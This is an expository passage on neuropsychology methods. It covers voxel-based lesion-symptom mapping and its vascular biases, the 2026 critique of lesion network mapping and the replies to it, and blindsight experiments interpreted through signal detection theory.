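1. Tracing. On each scan, a trained person or a computer program outlines the damaged tissue. A scan is made up of voxels, small cubes often one or two millimetres across, so the outline amounts to a list of the voxels that the patient has lost.

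2. Aligning. Brains differ in size and shape, so software stretches each scan to fit a standard template. A voxel with given coordinates then lies in roughly the same place in everyone.

3. Comparing. At each voxel, the researchers divide the patients into those with damage there and those without, and compare their colour vision. If 9 of the 12 patients with damage at a voxel have lost colour vision, and only 6 of the other 188 have, that voxel is a strong candidate. Statisticians call the method mass-univariate, because it runs a separate test at every voxel.

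4. Correcting. A map may contain 90,000 voxels. Even if damage had no effect on colour vision anywhere, about 4,500 of them would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. One solution is to shuffle the test scores among the patients, which breaks any link between lesion and score, and then repeat the whole analysis and note the strongest result anywhere in the brain. After thousands of shuffles, the researchers keep only the voxels whose real result beats 95% of these chance records.

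Some researchers instead use the shuffles to set a minimum size for a cluster of neighbouring voxels. *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) tested this correction on about 100 people with left-hemisphere strokes, and the resulting areas extended well beyond the true ones even at the strictest settings.

Pooling provides better controls than a single case usually has. Patients without damage at a given voxel have also had strokes, hospital stays and medication, so these are less likely to explain a difference between them and the patients with damage there. Someone who had poor colour vision before the stroke adds noise to the map, but one such person among 200 will rarely change the result. If the team recruits every stroke patient who arrives at a hospital, the unremarkable patients count as much as the striking ones.

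Large samples can also reveal effects that no single patient could establish. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a study of nearly 500 stroke patients linked some language deficits to damage at specific places in the right hemisphere. The finding is relevant to the dispute over whether the split-brain patients' right hemispheres were unusual in understanding words.

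Finally, pooling can help to distinguish the effects of damage to a region from the effects of damage to its neighbours. One patient may have lost both the colour area and the tissue next to it, while another has lost only the neighbouring tissue and sees colours normally. This works only if the lesions vary enough, but strokes tend to damage the brain in similar patterns.

### How blood vessels shift the map

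Imagine 100 stroke patients, 40 with a clot blocking the same artery and 60 with strokes elsewhere. Losing either half of area A abolishes a certain ability. Area B has nothing to do with that ability, but it lies close to the trunk of the artery, so all 40 strokes destroy it. Twenty of these strokes also destroy the front half of A, and the other twenty destroy the back half.

All 40 patients with damage at B have lost the ability, and the other 60 have kept it, so damage and loss match perfectly there. All 20 patients with damage to the front half of A have also lost the ability, but so have 20 of the 80 without damage there. The map therefore shows its strongest result at B, even though B plays no part in the ability.

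Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors are. They used scans of 581 people with recent strokes but simulated the symptoms, because nobody knows the true location of a function independently of lesion studies. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient whose lesion included that voxel as impaired, ran the standard analysis, and measured the distance from the voxel to the centre of the area the analysis picked out.

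The average error was 15.7 millimetres (standard deviation 9.15), enough to put a function in the wrong lobe of the brain. The pattern of errors followed the arteries. Points in the cortex tended to move inwards to the deep white matter, and many moved towards the middle cerebral artery.

It is unrealistic to expect an ability to depend on a single voxel, so the team repeated the exercise with whole areas from a standard map of the cortex. In this version, damage to at least a fifth of an area caused the symptom 90% of the time. The average error was 15.9 millimetres using the centre of a cluster, which may be a harsh measure, and 15.2 using its most significant point.

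Mah and colleagues also simulated a symptom that depended on either of two areas, one in the parietal lobe and one in the frontal lobe. Researchers have proposed that damage to either area causes neglect. The standard analysis put the centre of the critical region in the temporal lobe, where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. The simulation shows that damage to the parietal and frontal areas could have produced the earlier study's result, but it doesn't show that the study was wrong.

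Larger samples do not solve the problem. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, explain why by imagining a disease that destroys single voxels at random. With enough such patients, the standard analysis would map the brain correctly, even if an ability depended on several areas working together. But damage from real strokes follows the arteries, so a larger sample only makes researchers more confident about the wrong place. A second team that recruits new stroke patients will probably make the same mistake, and the matching results will look like a successful replication.

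### Analysing the whole lesion at once

Multivariate methods consider all the voxels together. Mah and colleagues trained a machine-learning program to predict impairment from each patient's entire pattern of damage, then tested it on other patients. In the neglect simulation, it correctly identified 80% of the impaired patients and 97% of the unimpaired ones, and the voxels it relied on most lay in the two correct areas. This kind of model can learn from the few patients whose damage breaks the usual pattern, such as someone who has lost B but not A. Without such patients, no method can separate the effects of the two areas.

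Other teams have tested methods on real lesions with invented symptoms. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* broke the lesions of people with language problems after a stroke into recurring patterns that closely resembled the territories of the branches of the middle cerebral artery. Using these patterns as the units of analysis reduced the displacement. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compared four methods on 581 stroke patients. The two that tested areas one at a time wrongly implicated several areas when only one mattered, and correcting for lesion size did not prevent this. The two multivariate methods were considerably more accurate.

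The largest test so far, *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping* (Pombo, Gray and colleagues, 2023), used 5,500 scans from 4,788 patients. Its method is generative, meaning it learns how lesions and deficits arise together. A neural network estimates a hidden map of the tissue that an ability depends on, predicts each patient's deficit from the overlap between this map and the lesion, and adjusts the map until it accounts well for both the lesions and the deficits. The method outperformed the standard analysis and two popular multivariate methods in every simulation, including those with few patients or noisy data.

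But Walker, Kurteff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* that later comparisons have found no universal advantage for multivariate methods, and that the older methods are easier to interpret. A researcher who uses a popular multivariate method also has to make about ten choices, such as the voxel size and how to correct for lesion size, and different choices can give different maps. Walker and colleagues propose a simpler model that predicts a patient's score from the amount of damage inside a candidate set of regions and the amount outside it. They report every set of regions that predicts the scores about equally well, so readers can see how many explanations the data allow.

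Each simulation assumes a rule for how damage produces a deficit. The better methods have recovered the areas that researchers built into their simulations, but they may do less well if real deficits depend on something else, such as how much each patient's brain has reorganised.

### Lesion network mapping

Some symptoms do not seem to come from damage to any one part of the brain. For example, people can lose their memory after damage outside the hippocampus. One explanation is diaschisis, in which a lesion disrupts distant areas connected to it, so lesions in different places could all disturb the same network.

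Researchers use lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, to look for this network. They mark the location of each patient's lesion on a standard brain. Then they use scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest to measure how closely activity at that location rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain. This gives a map of the regions normally connected to the lost tissue. Finally, they combine the maps from patients with the same symptom and look for regions that most of the maps share. A common criterion is that at least 75% of the lesions connect to the region.

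Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022) explain in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* that researchers have to use other people's scans because the patient's lesion no longer has any connections to measure. In effect, the average healthy brain replaces the patient's missing baseline, so the method relies on the universality assumption.

Brainstem lesions that cause coma overlap in one part of the tegmentum, an area in the core of the brainstem. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared people with damage to the cortex, of whom 16 had lost consciousness for a long time, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. Ordinary lesion-symptom mapping found no place in the cortex where damage was associated with losing consciousness. But people were more likely to have lost it if their lesion was in tissue whose activity normally falls when activity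 in the coma-related part of the brainstem rises. This tissue was spread across the brain, with slightly more of it towards the back.

The result suggests how cortical damage could affect consciousness without any one cortical area being responsible. But only 16 people had a prolonged loss of consciousness, and the study examined total loss, so it doesn't identify where any particular experience takes place. Damage to several places also seems to matter in the brainstem. According to *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, coma results from a combination of injuries within the network that keeps people awake, not from the loss of a single cluster of cells.

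Researchers have also used the method on blindsight, and found that the lesions of people who have it were associated with connections to the medial pulvinar, part of the thalamus. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection*, had reached a different conclusion by scanning 14 patients with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. In the patients with blindsight, a cortical area that responds to motion still had a working connection to the lateral geniculate nucleus, another part of the thalamus. Its connections to other candidate areas, including a different part of the pulvinar, did not distinguish patients with blindsight from those without it.

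Ajina and Bridge's evidence is more direct, because they measured the patients' own surviving connections, though their group was small and they studied only motion. Joutsa and colleagues list blindsight among the symptoms that ordinary mapping often fails to localise. But Willis, Hameed and colleagues have since used ordinary mapping to study the remaining vision of people who are blind in half of their visual field (*Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, 2025).

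A third application is to agency, the sense of controlling one's own actions. In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues studied what they called the localisation of free will. Their study included people with alien limb syndrome, whose arm or leg moves without their intending it, as if someone else were in control. The lesions were in many different places, but Darby and colleagues reported that these places belonged to a common network.

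### The 2026 critique

In December 2024 Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, was reading a lesion network study of psychosis and noticed that its network looked like the ones that other studies had found for addiction and depression. He kept finding the same map in studies of unrelated conditions, such as migraine and vertigo. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the resemblance to the method itself. They showed that the whole procedure reduces to a short formula:

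LNM = Σ(M × C)

C is a matrix, or table of numbers, that gives the strength of the connection between every pair of regions in the average healthy brain. M is a table of lesions with one row per patient, with a 1 in the column for the region the patient has lost and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying M by C gives each patient the row of C for their lost region, and Σ means adding these rows together. The team checked this shortcut against standard software on 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions, and the maps were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.96.

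A brain with only three regions shows what follows from this. Suppose that region 2 is a hub, with strong connections to both of the others, while regions 1 and 3 are only weakly connected:

| C | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Region 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Region 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

To map a symptom, a researcher averages the rows for the patients' lesions, which gives the same pattern as adding them. The next table shows maps for four imaginary symptoms.

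| Where the patients' lesions are | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in region 1, one in region 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| One in each region | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Two in region 1, one in region 2, three in region 3 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All in region 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Region 2 has the highest value for the first three symptoms because it is the hub, even though no patient with the first symptom has damage there. When there is one lesion in each region, the map is the sum of all the rows of C divided by three, so it contains no information about the symptom. The fourth symptom has a distinctive map only because all its lesions are in one place, and an ordinary lesion map would also have shown that.

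Real matrices have a thousand or more regions, but scattered lesions still sample the rows roughly evenly. According to van den Heuvel and colleagues, a map made from ten scattered lesions resembles the sum of all the rows (a correlation above 0.44), and a map made from 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, resembles it more closely (above 0.62).

The team then found 201 studies that had used or discussed the method, covering 101 conditions, and re-analysed 102 published maps. The average correlation between maps, ignoring sign, was 0.40. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of the maps. In 78 of the 102 maps, the resemblance to the sum of the rows was statistically significant.

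For example, Van den Heuvel's team rotated the lesions from the study of disrupted agency around the brain and made a new map. They did this 1,000 times, and the median correlation between the new maps and the original was 0.75. When they put the lesions in completely random places, the median was 0.84. Two maps with a correlation of 0.84 share about 70% of their variance, so most of the pattern in the agency map would have appeared wherever the lesions had been. Critics and defenders of the method disagree about whether the rest contains anything specific to agency.

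Van den Heuvel and colleagues think very little of it does. They described C using nine general properties, such as how strongly each region is connected overall and which large network it belongs to. These properties explained 93% of the variance in the maps, and the team attributed the rest to noise. This argument is weaker than the one from random lesions. If one symptom's lesions were mostly in the visual network and another's were mostly in the motor network, their maps would be quite different, but the same nine properties could explain both in different proportions.

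### Replies and new tests

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied within weeks. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they had known about the overlap and thought their existing tests dealt with it. They rely mainly on a specificity test, which compares the lesions that cause a symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. If both groups produce the hub pattern, it should cancel out, and any remaining difference should be specific to the symptom. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for instance, used 716 comparison lesions from 22 syndromes. Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their own data with statisticians' help and concluded that the method was sound.

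Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can solve the problem, because every map still comes from one matrix. His team had also examined the specificity test by simulating about 500,000 lesions, and found that it is easy to pass if the lesions overlap even slightly. With a modest amount of overlap, 64% of the simulated sets produced a significant network, and with somewhat more, 97% did. Real lesions often overlap because of the arteries, so a set of strokes might pass the test for a reason unrelated to the symptom. Comparison lesions help only if they have similar causes and come from similar patients. Aaron Boes, who helped to develop the method, recommends using well-matched comparison groups and checking whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients (The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*). Predicting symptoms is a more demanding test, and lesion network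 maps failed it in a 2020 study of stroke patients.

A third group of researchers has tried to repair the method with null models, which show what the map would look like if the locations of the lesions didn't matter. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. They kept only the regions where the real map exceeded what the random maps produced, so a hub has to show an especially strong connection to count.

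No region passed this test for migraine, for 100 lesions from a mixture of conditions or, reassuringly, for 100 random lesions. Regions passed for three other conditions. Those for visual deficits were in the visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, those for amnesia included the hippocampus, and those for stuttering were mainly in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The visual result is less impressive, because damage that causes visual deficits is usually in the visual system.

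Cui and colleagues also compared two kinds of anosognosia, in which people are unaware of their own disability. They used lesions from 95 people unaware of their paralysis and 24 unaware of their vision loss. The maps for the two groups shared a region near the middle of the brain that other studies have linked to body awareness. Outside that region, the paralysis map was mostly in motor areas and the vision map mostly in visual areas. This is the 2026 result that bears most directly on consciousness, though nobody has yet tested whether it predicts anosognosia in new patients.

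Van den Heuvel and colleagues had already compared lesion-based maps with maps of random lesions. Of the 78 maps with lesion data available, 70 did not differ significantly from the random ones, even by a lenient standard. This seems to conflict with Cui's findings, but the two teams used different random lesions and Cui reported results for only a few conditions. Cui's main results do not include disrupted agency, although the team had collected 48 lesions that cause alien limb syndrome.

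By late 2026 some users of the method had changed their practice. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* counts a shared map as evidence of a circuit for depression only if it exceeds what random locations produce. Nobody has established how many of the published maps would pass this kind of test. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed van den Heuvel's paper for the journal, thinks the pattern common to unrelated conditions may itself be worth explaining.

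The study of cortical damage and loss of consciousness is less exposed to the critique than the agency study. It tested whether connections to a brainstem region, chosen in advance, separated people who had lost consciousness from people who had not, rather than only averaging the lesions of those who had. A hub pattern that is the same for everyone could not separate the two groups. However, a difference in lesion size or location between the groups could also produce this result, so it needs confirming in other patients.

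### Rare lesions, crude tests and missing patients

A lesion map covers only the voxels damaged in enough patients, and better statistics cannot fill the gaps. Mah and colleagues required at least four lesions at a voxel, and even with 581 patients some of the brain did not meet that threshold. Walker and colleagues, who had about 100 patients, left out voxels with fewer than ten lesions when they applied the standard multivariate method. Areas left blank for this reason may still be important.

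This is a particular problem for theories of consciousness because many are about regions that exist on both sides of the brain, and a stroke usually damages only one. If one side alone is enough for an experience, whichever side it is, the map will show nothing on either side. Patients with damage on both sides are so rare that researchers usually have to study them one by one.

Large studies also tend to use simple measures, because testing hundreds of people at length is expensive. The study of cortical damage sorted people into three groups by how long they had been unconscious. Cui's visual patients had a blind part of their visual field, a problem with colours, or both, and the analysis treated them as one group. If a group mixes different conditions, a larger sample gives a more precise map of the mixture without separating the conditions. Finding out whether a patient has lost the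 experience of colour or only the names of colours takes hours of testing.

Studies also often leave out the patients with the most damage. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* studied 110 people but excluded those with large strokes of the middle cerebral artery, because such strokes typically cause severe language problems or neglect. That is reasonable in a study that depends on people following instructions. Someone in a vegetative state cannot take a test of colour vision, so maps of particular experiences can include only people conscious enough to cooperate.

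## What a patient's report reveals about experience

Researchers have to infer experience from what patients say or do, and a brain injury can change those responses as well as the experience itself. This problem remains even when patients can cooperate with every test, and larger samples don't solve it. A split-brain patient who says "I saw nothing" may be speaking for only one hemisphere. Someone with a poor memory may forget a faint image before answering a question about it, and someone with poor attention may overlook an object they could have seen. A patient who is tired, or who gave up expecting to see anything on one side years ago, may say no because it is the easiest answer. From the answer alone, the examiner can't distinguish these patients from one who had no experience at all.

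Blindsight is a good condition for studying this problem because what patients say about an object does not match what they can do with it.

### Guessing correctly in a blind field

Most visual signals reach the rest of the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. A stroke that destroys V1 on one side leaves the person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, a condition called hemianopia. Doctors map the blind area by asking the patient to look at a central point and press a button whenever a light appears elsewhere.

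Some signals take other routes. One connects the lateral geniculate nucleus to the motion area, and Ajina and Bridge found it still working in people with blindsight. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes another through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. These routes may explain blindsight.

Larry Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight", and his colleagues published the first detailed study of it in 1974. Their patient, D.B., had damage to V1 in the right hemisphere and said he saw nothing on his left. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, they first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights.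 He also did well in forced-choice tests, in which the patient must pick from a fixed set of answers even if it feels like guessing. When telling an X from an O, or a horizontal line from a vertical one, he was right far more often than the 50% expected from pure guessing.

The most studied patient is G.Y., who lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident when he was eight. In some conditions he can tell which way an object in his blind field is moving with almost perfect accuracy. T.N., who has damage to V1 on both sides, walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles in it.

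Popular accounts often exaggerate what these patients can do. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, by the philosopher Ian Phillips, reviews later experiments that show the limits of their abilities. D.B. could not tell two figures apart when their lines had matching orientations, such as a triangle with straight sides and one with curved sides. He had probably been detecting the orientations of lines rather than shapes. G.Y. could tell red patches from blue ones 92% of the time, but only 48% if he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared. He seems to have detected how strongly something changed rather than its colour.

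### How rare blindsight is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people with V1 damage have blindsight, since the patients are rare and the few group studies are small. In a 2004 study of seven people with hemianopia, including G.Y., only three could judge the moving stimuli at all, and all three said they were aware of them. In another study, none of three patients with V1 damage responded accurately without awareness, and two almost always said confidently that they had seen something. Derrien and colleagues cite a study of 17 patients with V1 damage, only some of whom had blindsight.

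Much of what researchers believe about blindsight therefore comes from a few people, especially G.Y. He was injured as a child, and scans show unusual connections in his brain, so he may not be typical even of people with blindsight. Metal clips in D.B.'s brain have prevented anyone from mapping his lesion properly. If a small island of V1 survived, it might account for his abilities, though *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* points out that surviving islands explain only some cases.

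### Seeing as a decision

Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say so. In Morales, Chiang and Lau's account (*Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, 2015), a stimulus produces an internal response whose strength varies from trial to trial. Because the brain is noisy, there is some response even when nothing is there. A person says "seen" when the response exceeds a level called the criterion. Someone who hates to report things that aren't there will set a strict criterion, and someone who hates to miss anything will set a lax one.

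Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average response to a stimulus and the average response to nothing, in standard deviations. Suppose that d′ is 1, which is fairly weak, and that both kinds of response follow a normal distribution. The table shows how often the person says "seen" for different criteria, which are measured in standard deviations above the average response to nothing.

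| Criterion | Says "seen" when there is a stimulus | Says "seen" when there is nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% |

With the strictest criterion, the person denies seeing the stimulus on 93% of trials, and a doctor would probably call them blind there.

Now the examiner flashes a light in one of two intervals and asks which it was. The person no longer needs a criterion, because they can pick the interval with the stronger response. The response is 1 higher on average in the interval with the light. Each response varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The person is right whenever the response with the light is the stronger one, which happens about 76% of the time. On trials where neither response reaches the criterion of 2.5, they would sincerely say that they saw nothing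 in either interval, but they would still choose correctly about 75% of the time.

Blindsight could therefore come from a single weak signal and a strict criterion. John Campion and two colleagues made this argument in 1983, and Phillips has revived it.

### The case for weak conscious vision

Phillips thinks people with blindsight have conscious vision that is severely degraded and unlike normal sight, and that they don't acknowledge it because they apply a strict criterion for saying that they see something. If so, their reports should change when the question changes.

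G.Y.'s reports about his blind field changed with the instructions he was given. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed white spots there. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he pressed almost only for spots near the centre of his gaze, where a little of his V1 survives. When they told him to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the blind field. Another patient, E.Y., had done much the same in Weiskrantz's laboratory. In a third experiment, G.Y. had to say in which of two intervals a black circle had flashed. When he knew where to expect it, he was right 98% and 97% of the time at two locations, and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials.

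Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured G.Y.'s criterion in a yes/no test at 1.87 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two distributions. The strictest criterion in the table is 2 standard deviations above that midpoint, so the worked example is close to his real behaviour.

G.Y. might be so strict for several reasons. Healthy people also tend to be cautious about very faint images. What he has in his blind field may be so unlike ordinary sight that "seeing" seems the wrong word. He described a moving object as like "a black shadow moving on a black background". He has also thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and has sat through many long and tedious experiments. Phillips adds that G.Y. has read the papers about himself and knows that scientists are interested in him because he supposedly does not see. This is speculation about his motives, but researchers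 would worry about such motives in any other volunteer.

Phillips also appeals to simplicity. Any explanation of ordinary vision needs a conscious signal and a criterion, and the usual account of blindsight adds a second, unconscious signal. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), he argues more generally that researchers should assume all perception is conscious until the evidence forces them to conclude otherwise.

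In one experiment, Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked G.Y. to say where a striped patch did *not* appear. As the contrast rose, he did better in his sighted field but worse in his blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he picked the patch's actual location 62% of the time, nearly as often as when he was supposed to pick it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, because if it had been conscious he could have used it to follow the instruction. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have chosen the location that gave the stronger impression unless he definitely saw the patch, in which case he switched to the other location. If he had a strict criterion for definitely seeing it, he would hardly ever switch. This rule fits the results, though nobody has tested whether he used it.

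### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that people with blindsight are aware of some stimuli but dispute that this awareness explains what they can do. Their main evidence is a study in which G.Y. was given weaker stimuli on his good side so that he would be equally accurate on both sides. He was, but he reported awareness on 43% of trials on his good side and 3% on his blind side.

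A cautious temperament cannot explain this, because it was the same man in the same session. He also bet money on his answers, and he bet high just as often for the blind side as for the other, so he wasn't more timid about it. But his bets followed his accuracy from trial to trial less closely for the blind side. He seemed to know that he usually did well there, but not on which trials.

Phillips answers that equal accuracy does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop signal by its position, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can recognise it by its colour, so both get it right with quite different experiences. G.Y. may likewise have had a vague impression on one side and a clear image on the other, and set a different criterion for each. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc. Even within the blind field, G.Y.'s reports of awareness can change when the same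 stimulus moves, without a matching change in his accuracy. They ask what would make the experience less "visual" in one place than in the other.

They also argue that a feeling that *something* happened cannot explain how a patient knows which way a line was tilted. This objection is strong against some of Phillips's examples but weaker against others. D.B. said that an O felt "smooth" and an X "jagged", and G.Y. said that red produced a stronger feeling than green. With only two possible answers, vague impressions like these may be enough to choose correctly. It is harder for Phillips to explain why D.B. sometimes did better in conditions that removed any experience he would acknowledge. If one signal produced both his choices and his experience, his accuracy should usually rise and fall with his experience.

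In theory, d′ in a two-option forced-choice test should be √2 times d′ in a yes/no test, whatever the criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y. followed this rule for moving stimuli in his blind field, but with still ones he did better in the forced-choice test than his yes/no answers predicted. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with V1 lesions on one side. A strict criterion cannot produce this gap, because d′ already accounts for the criterion.

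An unstable criterion can explain why G.Y. seemed less sensitive to still objects in the yes/no test than in the forced-choice test. If his criterion drifted from trial to trial, his yes/no answers would be more erratic and his sensitivity would seem lower than it was, but the forced-choice test would be unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested this themselves. Both sides take it seriously but disagree about why the criterion would drift only for still objects. Phillips suggests that G.Y. has too little everyday experience of using his blind field to settle on a stable criterion. Michel and Lau point out that this would apply to moving objects as well, unless he uses motion there in daily life, for which there is no evidence. They propose that he is conscious of the moving objects, which helps him keep his criterion steady, and not of the still ones. Phillips also warns that the √2 rule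 sometimes fails in healthy people. So far, the result for moving objects favours Phillips, and the result for still ones supports neither side clearly.

### Scales with more than two answers

If patients are reluctant to say "seen", offering them weaker options may help. Morten Overgaard and a colleague developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale by asking healthy people to describe the clarity of briefly flashed shapes in their own terms. Its four levels are no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image, and a clear image.

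*Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) was the first study to use the scale in blindsight. The patient, G.R., was a 31-year-old woman who had lost part of her sight after a haemorrhage. She had to say whether a triangle, a circle or a square had appeared. When she could answer only "seen" or "not seen", she said "not seen" for 26 of the 33 shapes in her blind area, and identified 12 of those 26 correctly. When she used the scale instead, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, as it did in her good field.

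The study is small, and the blindsight it was meant to explain is doubtful. Someone guessing among three shapes would get about 9 of 26 right, so a score of 12 could easily be luck. G.R. also had short-term memory problems after the haemorrhage. Her test results seemed stable by the time of the experiments, about three weeks into her rehabilitation, but a patient's ability to give reliable reports can still be changing at that stage.

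Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, ran a larger version with S.L., a 45-year-old woman whose left V1 had been completely destroyed. She judged the orientation, colour, contrast and movement of stimuli in her blind field, with 320 trials for each kind of stimulus. When she could answer only "seen" or "guessed", she said "seen" on 11% of trials on average, and her guesses were better than chance for four of the five kinds. With the four-level scale, she reported at least a glimpse on 65% of trials, and she did no better than chance on the trials where she reported no experience.

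Mazzi and colleagues concluded that S.L. has conscious vision, not blindsight, and Phillips cites her in support of his view. Michel and Lau object that she did no better than chance on four of the five tasks even when she reported a glimpse. The results support their objection. In the first experiment, S.L. got the colour right 60% of the time when she said she had guessed. In the second, she was right on about 50% of trials when she reported no experience and 51% when she reported a glimpse. If her earlier success had come from glimpses she was too cautious to mention, she should have succeeded when she did report a glimpse. Instead she lost the ability, perhaps because the second experiment mixed in much harder stimuli and trials with no stimulus. Only the results for contrast clearly fit Phillips's account. She reported some experience on 99% of those trials, and was right 66% of the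 time after a glimpse and 77% of the time when the image was almost clear.

The wording of a scale can also determine what researchers find. Clémentine Garric and colleagues designed one that separates "I felt something" from "I saw something", because patients often describe feeling something on their blind side. Half of their patients reported stimuli accurately on this scale but did no better than chance at detecting or identifying them in forced-choice tests. Derrien and colleagues call this "blindsense", which is almost the opposite of blindsight, and acknowledge that it needs further confirmation.

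### Eight patients with cerebral blindness

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, December 2025) reports on eight people who were blind in part of their visual field after damage to the brain's visual pathway. The patients looked at a central cross and pressed a key whenever they noticed a red figure, however faintly, while a camera recorded their pupils, blinks and tiny eye movements. After each block of trials, they also told the experimenters whether they had seen or sensed anything in the blind field.

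All eight reported some experience or sensation in the blind field. Four did so often, and one of them described the images as washed out, while another said they were like a bad signal. The other four did so on fewer than 10% of trials, about 6 to 12 times each. They were unsure about some of these, and some happened because their eyes had moved away from the cross, so it would be a mistake to treat all eight as having lasting conscious vision there. Two of the four who often noticed something were never fully blind where the figures appeared, because the team couldn't find a spot on the screen where they noticed nothing.

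The most instructive patient was P4, a 63-year-old man who had had a stroke. In the first test he responded to none of the red figures in his blind field, but his pupils, blinks and eye movements reacted to the stimuli there. When the experimenters interviewed him again, he mentioned occasional feelings of movement, vibration or static, which he had assumed were random and unrelated to the experiment. They then asked him to press a key whenever he had any such feeling, whether or not he thought it came from the screen. He responded to 54% of the figures, and never when there was nothing there. He also had to say which way each of them was turned, and was right on 34 out of 54 (63%), slightly but significantly better than chance. He described his answers as guesses.

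P4's first answers were honest, and a strict criterion only partly explains them. He had an experience but did not know it was relevant to the question. Another patient, P8, often noticed the stimuli but could not tell the red ones from the grey ones, so he decided not to respond. An experimenter who looked only at the key presses would have concluded that both men saw nothing.

Eye responses helped reveal these mistakes, but they are not a test for consciousness. P5's blinks and small eye movements responded to stimuli in her blind field much as they did to stimuli in her good field, though she rarely reported anything. She may have been processing the images unconsciously, or having experiences that she didn't report. Kronemer and colleagues say their data cannot rule out either possibility.

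### What better measurement can settle

Good experiments can show whether a patient's criterion is strict, whether it changes with the instructions, and whether awareness and accuracy rise together. They can also uncover experiences that a yes/no question misses. Such experiments are enough to rule out the simplest description of blindsight, that a patient has no experience of any kind in the blind field. In *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, Kim and Chong (2026) reach a similar conclusion about healthy people. They think researchers have overestimated unconscious perception by ignoring partial awareness, but they don't deny that unconscious perception exists.

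Measurement can also help when someone doubts a patient's honesty. Lane, Liou and colleagues (2024), in *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis*, describe J.K., a Taiwanese athlete who became blind after a car accident. His scans showed no damage to V1, and he could still hit a ball, so a court found him guilty of fraud. Lane and colleagues recorded his brain's responses to faces, including his own, scanned him during other tasks, and found differences from healthy people that fitted his account. His case was atypical, since he sometimes saw a patch of colour where the ball had been, and played better when he ignored it.

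Experiments can show that an image a patient reports does not come from what is actually at the place where he sees it. *Conscious vision in blindness* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes F.S., who has a blind area on his right. When a bar moved across this area, he consistently reported seeing the whole bar, even when an opaque strip covered the part that fell in the blind area. His brain must have been filling in the gap from what he could see above and below it. Thirty healthy people who watched a similar partly covered bar said they knew it was continuous but did not see the middle.

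We can test some claims about V1 without resolving the dispute over unconscious vision, because Phillips and his critics agree that some patients have some awareness in their blind fields. S.L. reported glimpses although scans found no activity in what remained of her left V1 and magnetic stimulation there produced no flashes of light. She hardly ever reported glimpsing a bar's orientation or movement when there was no stimulus, so her reports were not random. If her glimpses were visual, her case is good evidence against the claim that nobody can have any visual experience without V1, but not against the weaker claim that normal sight depends on it.

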